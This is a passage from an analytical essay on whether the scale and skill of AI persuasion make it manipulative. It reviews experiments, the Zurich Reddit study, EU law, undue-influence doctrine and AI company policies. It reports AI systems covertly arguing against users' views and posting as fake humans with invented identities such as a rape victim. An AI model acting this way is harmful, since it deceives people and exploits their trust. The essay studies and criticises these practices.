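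Chatbots' advantage over adverts seems to hold for newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Anthropic's Claude models persuaded most and xAI's Grok least. But adverts can also reach voters who aren't willing to talk to a chatbot.

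### Eight weeks of hidden argument

One way round this problem is to persuade people through a chatbot they already use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a preregistered field experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, and afterwards had a single conversation openly aimed at changing their minds.

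Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

If being hidden is what makes persuasion manipulative, the covert chatbot was clearly manipulative, because its users thought they had an ordinary assistant and could not easily have discovered that it was working against their opinions. The open conversation was not manipulative by the same standard, yet it had by far the larger effect. The number of minds a technique changes is therefore a poor guide to whether it is manipulative. On this evidence, someone who worries about mass persuasion because it could affect an election should worry more about the open kind.

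This doesn't show that hiding an aim makes an argument weaker, because the groups differed in how much argument they heard as well as in what they knew. The open conversation was about persuasion from the start, while the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot, which always discussed the policy at issue, was more persuasive when people had not seen its instructions. The two results are consistent if concealment helps once a conversation has reached the subject, but a persuader that must also hide its interest in the subject seldom gets that far.

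The estimate of 1 point is also imprecise. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically make two of them differ by about 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier views. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a large covert effect, but it can hardly distinguish no effect from a shift of one person in a hundred, which would be enough to decide the close treaty vote described earlier.

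Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The treaty campaign faces the same limit, since its system is strongly and openly persuasive but cannot influence people who don't want to talk to it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a mark called a delta to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich, who have kept their names private, posted AI-written replies there from accounts that passed as human.

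Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. The system randomly assigned each post to one of three versions. In the generic version, language models received only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The "community aligned" version used a model the team had trained on past replies that earned deltas. The system wrote sixteen candidate replies, a model selected one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content.

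| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

These rates put the personalised version in the 99th percentile of the forum's users, but they should be discounted somewhat. The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded posts that were later deleted. A delta records that a user found a reply worth reconsidering her view for, and that effect may not last a day. The AI also had an advantage over the human users, because a judge chose each of its replies from sixteen drafts.

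The accounts also made false claims about themselves. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify the 1,532 AI comments that the moderators later released. It found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or a past trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience that no AI could have had. About 44% treated a vivid case as evidence of how common something was. Earlier studies of the forum had found that most human replies make no claim to authority. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of what an honest persuader would achieve. Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will not follow research ethics either.

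In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) told users about the experiment in April 2025. The false identities they listed included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Nobody had consented to take part or to have their personal details inferred, and the forum banned undisclosed AI. The researchers had also switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study as too important to forgo, and said disclosure would have made it unfeasible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it considered the risks minimal and declined to oppose publication. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

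Most of these objections would apply to much smaller experiments.

| Objection | Does it apply to a single comment? | Would labels and permission remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The writer claimed a false identity | Yes | Only if the false identity went too |
| The writer hid that it was an AI | Yes | Yes |
| Users had not agreed to an experiment | Yes | Yes, if the users themselves agreed |
| The system inferred personal details | Yes | Yes, if users agreed to that as well |
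| Users may stop trusting one another | Hardly | Largely |

A graduate student who posed as a rape survivor to win one argument would have done the same kind of wrong. People could also object without knowing the delta rates. Even if the accounts had persuaded nobody, they would still have deceived people who had not consented, so the case gives little support to the skill-gap argument.

Scale matters because of the damage it can do to trust. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. Gilbert asks whether people will trust that they aren't engaging with bots, and whether the community can serve its purpose if they don't. More than 1,500 comments could undermine that trust among four million users in a way that one fake survivor hardly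 could, especially since users never raised the suspicion that an AI had written them. The moderators wrote that "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." No single conversation has this effect on a group, which resembles Benn and Lazar's worry about citizens who might be Cylons. But the effect grew out of concealment, and a campaign that labelled its comments and kept to forums that welcomed it would do much less to make users suspect each other.

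The moderators also call the forum "a decidedly human space". On that ground, a community could object even to an honest, labelled AI that posted a single comment. It would be objecting to the AI's presence, whatever technique the AI used.

### Getting a hearing

Linch and Simon think there is little sign of AI's influence so far, as does Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* One might expect to see that influence by now if AI can out-argue professionals. Linch explicitly gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's real-world effects than to the experiments.

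The closest real counterpart to the mass version of the treaty campaign is the use of language models to text voters in the 2026 American midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes candidates who did this. One was Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who is "personally pretty against AI" and found the decision to use it probably the most complicated of the campaign. The systems work from campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of conversations a day, and sometimes try to change voters' minds. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and at most 340 long conversations.

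If every voter who replied were as persuadable as the people in the open conversation that Velez and colleagues arranged, the campaign would win over 21% of 1,700, or 357 people. That is about 1 in 280 of the voters it targeted, whereas the treaty campaign needed 1 in 101 for a tie. The real figure is probably lower, because people who answer a campaign's texts may well agree with it already.

Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, similarly reports that 73 of 8,000 people, just under 1%, were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Tadepalli argues that participants in experiments have volunteered their attention, treat the AI as a trusted source and may not hold their views very strongly. Simon expects the difficulty of getting attention to limit AI persuasion "for good and ill", so a campaign with an excellent case for a treaty would face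 it too.

Tadepalli's broader evidence is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards Republicans. But this evidence concerns adverts, and the experiments found AI strongest in conversation. A four-point polling error could also have many causes, and could easily hide a one-point effect in the opposite direction.

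Foreign influence operations have done no better, as far as anyone can tell. OpenAI's first report on them covered five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

### What observers could miss

OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and these may be the clumsy ones. Tadepalli also argues from experience that the bot accounts people see on social media don't seem to persuade anybody. But the bots people notice may be unrepresentative, since the Zurich accounts went unrecognised for four months in a forum full of people who argue as a hobby. The lack of evidence for successful persuasion is therefore not a reliable sign that it isn't happening. It is hardly a reason to believe in hidden successes either, since we would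 see much the same thing if there were none.

Access may also be getting easier. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans are turning to chatbots for election information, and that some chatbots have recommended candidates. In a Pew survey from earlier in 2026, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, said they used them to search for information. A company that wanted to sway these people would not have to text them, because they start the conversations themselves. If a fifth of the treaty's opponents had an openly persuasive conversation and 21% of those changed sides, the campaign would win over about 4% of opponents, four times what it needs.

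The experiment by Velez and colleagues is evidence against the most worrying version of this idea, in which an assistant covertly steers the people who rely on it. But their chatbot had to wait for one economic policy to come up. A voter who asks her assistant which candidate to choose has raised the subject herself, trusts the assistant enough to ask, and may not know that its maker has a preference. Her case lies between the covert and the open conversations, and the effect could be anywhere from 1 to 21 points.

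The effects of repeated use might also add up. The Huxiu commentary suggests that if one AI became the gateway to search, shopping and political information, small effects could give its owner great power, although it adds that people have tended to exaggerate the influence of each new medium. The total depends on how fast the effects fade. In the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If a persuader adds *d* points every month and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next, the total will never exceed *d* ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7*d*. If the 1 point that Velez and colleagues found had built up this way over two months, it would level off at about 1.2 points. That may be too low, because fading seems to slow down. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five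 to ten months.

Surveys may also be measuring the wrong thing. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy that left people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. A poll that records only which side people are on would not detect this change. The change may not be harmful, since someone who becomes less certain about housing policy may have become more reasonable.

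### Less wrong, or only less harmful?

The field evidence only conditionally supports the scale argument's premise that small changes in individuals add up to a large outcome. Open conversations can change enough minds to swing a close election if enough people take part. Very few do so far, though that could change within a few years. The studies barely test the claim that one voice replaces many, because participants in all of them could still hear from everyone else. People increasingly use chatbots for election information, which makes that claim more plausible but does not show that they have stopped listening to other sources. No field study could establish the premise that such effects make a technique wrong.

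Covert AI persuasion can be seriously wrong even if it barely works. Suppose a company, outside any experiment, set its assistant to argue covertly against its customers' views for eight weeks. A customer who found out would probably be angry before she asked whether it had worked. She used the assistant on the understanding that it was helping her, and the company broke that understanding by giving the assistant another purpose.

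Benn and Lazar would reply that manipulation shows less disrespect when it is unlikely to succeed. That may lessen the wrong of trying to control a customer's decision, but it doesn't lessen the breach of trust. It is also an awkward defence for a company that chose a method with a small effect on each customer because it had so many customers. The defence depends, too, on what the company expected. If it wrongly expected the method to work, its customers were lucky, but the attempt was as disrespectful as a successful one. A weak effect therefore greatly reduces the harm of covert persuasion but reduces its wrongness only a little, if at all.

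If the arguments in the open conversation were honest and people were free to reject them, moving opinion by 21 points wronged nobody more than moving it by 1 point would have, though the larger effect gives the persuader more reason to be right.

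## How laws, developers' rules and public opinion treat scale and skill

People who write laws and company policies have to decide in advance which persuaders to restrict. Their decisions are some evidence of people's considered views on manipulation, but drafters also care about what an authority can prove, what enforcement costs and who will object to a rule. Many wrongs are also legal, including most lies to friends. Companies have their own interests to consider as well. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a similar document for the Claude models, calls Claude central to the company's commercial success.

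So no rule can prove that scale or skill makes persuasion wrong, but what triggers a rule can suggest what its drafters believed. A law that counted a message as manipulative because ten million people received it would imply that its drafters accepted the strongest claim about scale, while one that only required large persuaders to take more care would fit the modest claim that scale raises the stakes.

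### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, break it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

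1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing the ability of a person or group to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

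The volunteer version of the treaty campaign does not meet the first condition because a volunteer is not an AI system. The Act regulates only AI, so this does not show that using AI makes a technique worse.

The other versions meet the first condition, so the next question is whether the script uses a banned technique. The Commission counts techniques as purposefully manipulative if they are designed, or objectively aim, to undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Even an open campaign with true facts, which seems innocent by this standard, might use a banned technique if it stressed the inspectors' right of entry so that listeners would overlook a government's right to refuse them. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content, and the Commission also notes that accurate information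 can be misleading under European consumer law.

To decide whether a technique impairs people's decisions, authorities normally consider an average member of the targeted group, though they can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. The Commission borrows this test from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed and careful, and nobody has to prove that some percentage of consumers were misled by a practice. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), may appeal to reason and emotions but explains the system's objectives and how it works. The treaty campaign already announces its aim, but to be safe it should probably also say that it selects facts and adjusts them to the listener.

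Even a dishonest version of the campaign might escape the ban because it might not meet the fourth condition. The Commission mainly has in mind physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and a voter who changes her mind about a treaty does not necessarily suffer any of them. Opponents could argue that the treaty would put people out of work, but after the conversation, that harm would still depend on millions of other votes and a government's decision.

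Scale matters mainly at this last step. The Commission says the number of people harmed is relevant to whether the harm is significant, but the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. So ten million trivial harms would apparently not be enough, much as many philosophers deny that any number of minor headaches could outweigh a death. Persuasion that uses no banned technique also falls outside the ban, however large its audience. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the Commission's view that using AI to personalise adverts is "not inherently manipulative", and *Recital 29* of the Act makes a similar allowance for common commercial practices that comply with the law.

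The ban gives the skill-gap argument more support. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts. As a result, the ban can cover techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. An openly persuasive virtuoso could fall under it, at least if its methods undermined free choice. One of the Commission's examples, background sound or images that make people anxious, is quite unlike a very good argument. A much closer example is a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages for her, and influences her choices to the point of significant harm. The virtuoso also tailors its case to the listener, so this skill could count against it if such harm followed.

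A neighbouring ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Because this means vulnerable compared with other people rather than with the machine, the ban does not protect an ordinary adult facing a superhuman debater. The average-person test may protect that adult better, since a persuader so skilled that a reasonably careful adult could no longer make an informed decision would meet the third condition, and nobody would need to measure its skill.

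The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans in Article 5 narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. This is a good reason to keep doubtful cases out of Article 5, but it doesn't affect whether those cases are manipulation.

### Duties that begin at 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act has one rule about how platforms influence users and another about scale. The first, Article 25, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Small companies are exempt, but the rule covers platforms much smaller than Facebook or YouTube.

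Further duties depend on the number of users. If a platform or search engine averages at least 45 million users a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, the Commission can designate it as "very large". The company must then assess the risks its service poses to society at least once a year, including foreseeable harm to public debate and elections. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits, and keep a public archive of the adverts it shows.

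These duties don't imply that a very large platform has manipulated anyone. Reaching 45 million users makes no important moral difference; the drafters needed a threshold, and a tenth of the population is easy to remember.

The treaty campaign would not have these duties, because it reaches only ten million people and a chatbot that holds private conversations is not a platform for publishing what users post. But if the campaign advertised on a very large platform, the archive would let its opponents see the adverts, which would partly answer the worry that nobody can find out what the public is hearing. The platform would also have to consider whether its own systems gave one side undue power over the election. Under this law, control over public debate is a reason for supervision, whether or not any single message is manipulative.

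### One party's power over another

The contract-law doctrine of undue influence is much older and does not depend on the size of an audience. In English law, a person can escape a contract or take back a gift that someone obtained through improper influence. She may prove the influence directly, for instance by showing that she was threatened. Often she cannot, and the House of Lords explained in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001) how a court may infer it instead.

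Someone challenging a transaction must first show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. The law presumes this for some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient. She must then show that the transaction calls for an explanation because people in such a relationship don't ordinarily do that kind of thing. If she shows both, the other party has to produce evidence that she acted of her own free will. He might show that she had independent advice, though that is not always enough. If he fails, she can have the transaction set aside.

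*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shows that a gift can be recoverable even when the stronger party has done little wrong. Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave her property to its superior. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The judges did not accuse the superior of bad faith, but they thought Miss Allcard could have recovered what remained of her gifts if she had asked in time. She lost because she left in 1879 and did not sue until 1885.

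Suppose the virtuoso persuader asks a listener for money as well as her vote. A gift of her house would need an explanation, though a gift of £20 would not. Even then, the persuader's brilliance alone would not satisfy the first requirement, because the listener doesn't depend on a stranger, however brilliant. She might well depend on an assistant she had consulted every day for a year. If a court accepted that she did, the campaign would have to show that she gave freely. Because the campaign has the records, it could show this more easily than she could prove the opposite.

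Unlike a gift or a contract, a vote cannot be taken back after the election. British election law has an offence called undue influence, but it covers means such as violence, threats and deceiving voters about how an election is run.

The doctrine of undue influence supports a limited version of the skill-gap argument. Judges have long thought that inequality between two people can make influence suspect even when no one can identify a trick. But the inequality they have in mind comes more from trust and dependence than from skill at arguing, and a presumption of undue influence can be rebutted. A doctor who accepts a large gift from a patient can keep it by showing that the patient decided freely.

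### What AI companies ask of their own models

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 describes manipulation by its mechanism, as influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses someone's rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion if they are accurate and relevant. Scale is a separate concern. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so Anthropic asks it to offer balanced perspectives and to be reticent about its opinions on divisive political questions. Copies of a model also share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so their mistakes are correlated and can compound. Both concerns resemble the argument about one persuader replacing many, and neither makes an honest argument manipulative.

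This reticence applies to Claude's own opinions. A user can still ask for a persuasive essay, so the scale of Claude's influence does not by itself rule out arguing one side on someone else's behalf.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new text with the old and reports that the "red-line principles" have not changed. In one of them, OpenAI promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. That phrase describes how someone spreads manipulation and does not imply that spreading an honest message makes it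 manipulative.

The new text also bears on persuaders who think they know what a listener would conclude on reflection. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model may help a user reflect but should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Suppose the virtuoso correctly predicted that a listener would support the treaty after a week of reading. By this standard, it could offer her the reading, but the prediction would not entitle it to act as if she had already done the reading and made up her mind.

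The 2025 version had a more specific rule about politics, which neither users nor developers could override. It barred the model from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. The model could write a persuasive speech for a candidate, addressed to everybody, but not a letter playing on a particular neighbour's insecurities. The rule was stricter about persuading one person than a whole nation, which is almost the reverse of the scale argument.

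In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wanted the model to give him relevant information and general arguments but not to tailor its persuasion to him, because otherwise anyone could get round the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The rule would have let the campaign use the model to write one script for everyone, but not separate appeals to parents and engineers. This is stricter than El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking, which puts personalisation among the less risky mechanisms. OpenAI explained its caution partly by the models' growing powers of persuasion, so skill influenced the rule. Its separate usage policies banned political campaigning, including producing political messages at scale, and would have prohibited the mass version entirely.

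Google DeepMind goes furthest in treating skill itself as a reason for safeguards. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists capabilities that call for special precautions. A model reaches the threshold if it is so good at manipulation that someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably be expected to result. A model can reach this threshold before it has manipulated anybody, so the virtuoso's system might need safeguards even if it had only ever talked to one person, provided that its skill could serve manipulation as well as honest argument.

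OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it to the Model Spec and its usage rules. The two companies could agree on what manipulation is and still disagree about whether to track persuasion as a dangerous capability. DeepMind's approach makes sense if the main danger is what a model could do for someone who misuses it, and OpenAI's makes sense if rules about use can contain that danger.

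### Asking the public

People's reactions to particular cases of persuasion are also evidence. In *Public Attitudes Towards Algorithmic Personalization and Use of Personal Data Online*, Kozyreva and colleagues (2021) surveyed roughly a thousand people in each of Germany, Britain and the United States. People tended to accept personalised services, but in all three countries they objected to personalised political campaigning, whatever their own politics, which fits OpenAI's 2025 rule. The questions were about online systems with huge audiences, so the survey doesn't show whether people would also object to a volunteer who adjusts what she says from door to door.

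People may judge a machine less harshly than a person who does the same thing. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues (2022) found that people were less outraged by sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm was responsible, partly because they did not think it was prejudiced. They might similarly excuse an AI persuader because it seems to want nothing from them. But the study did not test persuasion, and the anger at the Zurich researchers shows that people do not always excuse AI persuaders. The Zurich case cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the accounts also lied about who they were.

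None of this evidence separates the effects of the kind of speaker, the size of the audience and the skill gap. An experiment could do so by giving everyone the same transcript of a conversation about the treaty. It would randomly vary three facts about the conversation: whether the speaker was a human or an AI, whether the campaign held one such conversation or ten million, and whether the speaker had ordinary skill or could have argued the other side so well that hardly anyone would have found a flaw. In the version with human speakers and ten million conversations, many volunteers would use one script under one controller. All participants would read that the campaign was open about its aim and that the treaty passed by a wide margin, so that they wouldn't be reacting to a lie or to a changed election result.

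Participants would then answer three separate questions, because asking only "Is this acceptable?" would mix up the three claims about scale. The table shows what each claim predicts when the audience grows from one person to ten million.

| Claim about scale | "Did the speaker manipulate the listener?" | "Was it wrong to run this campaign?" | "How carefully should the campaign check its facts?" |
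|---|---|---|---|
| It turns persuasion into manipulation | More often yes | More often yes | More carefully |
| It creates a different wrong | No change | More often yes | More carefully |
| It only raises the stakes | No change | No change | More carefully |

The same questions would work for skill, but with a shared transcript, participants would learn about the speaker's skill without experiencing it. A second experiment could let participants talk to persuaders of different ability before judging them.

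The researchers would need about 1,050 people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from any one of the three facts, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 4,200 to have the same chance of detecting that scale matters more when the speaker is an AI, if its effect were 0.2 standard deviations larger in that case.

People are also bad at responding to large numbers. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people judged the campaign the same way whether it had one listener or ten million, they might think that scale is morally irrelevant, or they might not have taken in the number. Showing some participants both versions would make the number hard to miss, but it would also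 suggest to them that the number should matter.
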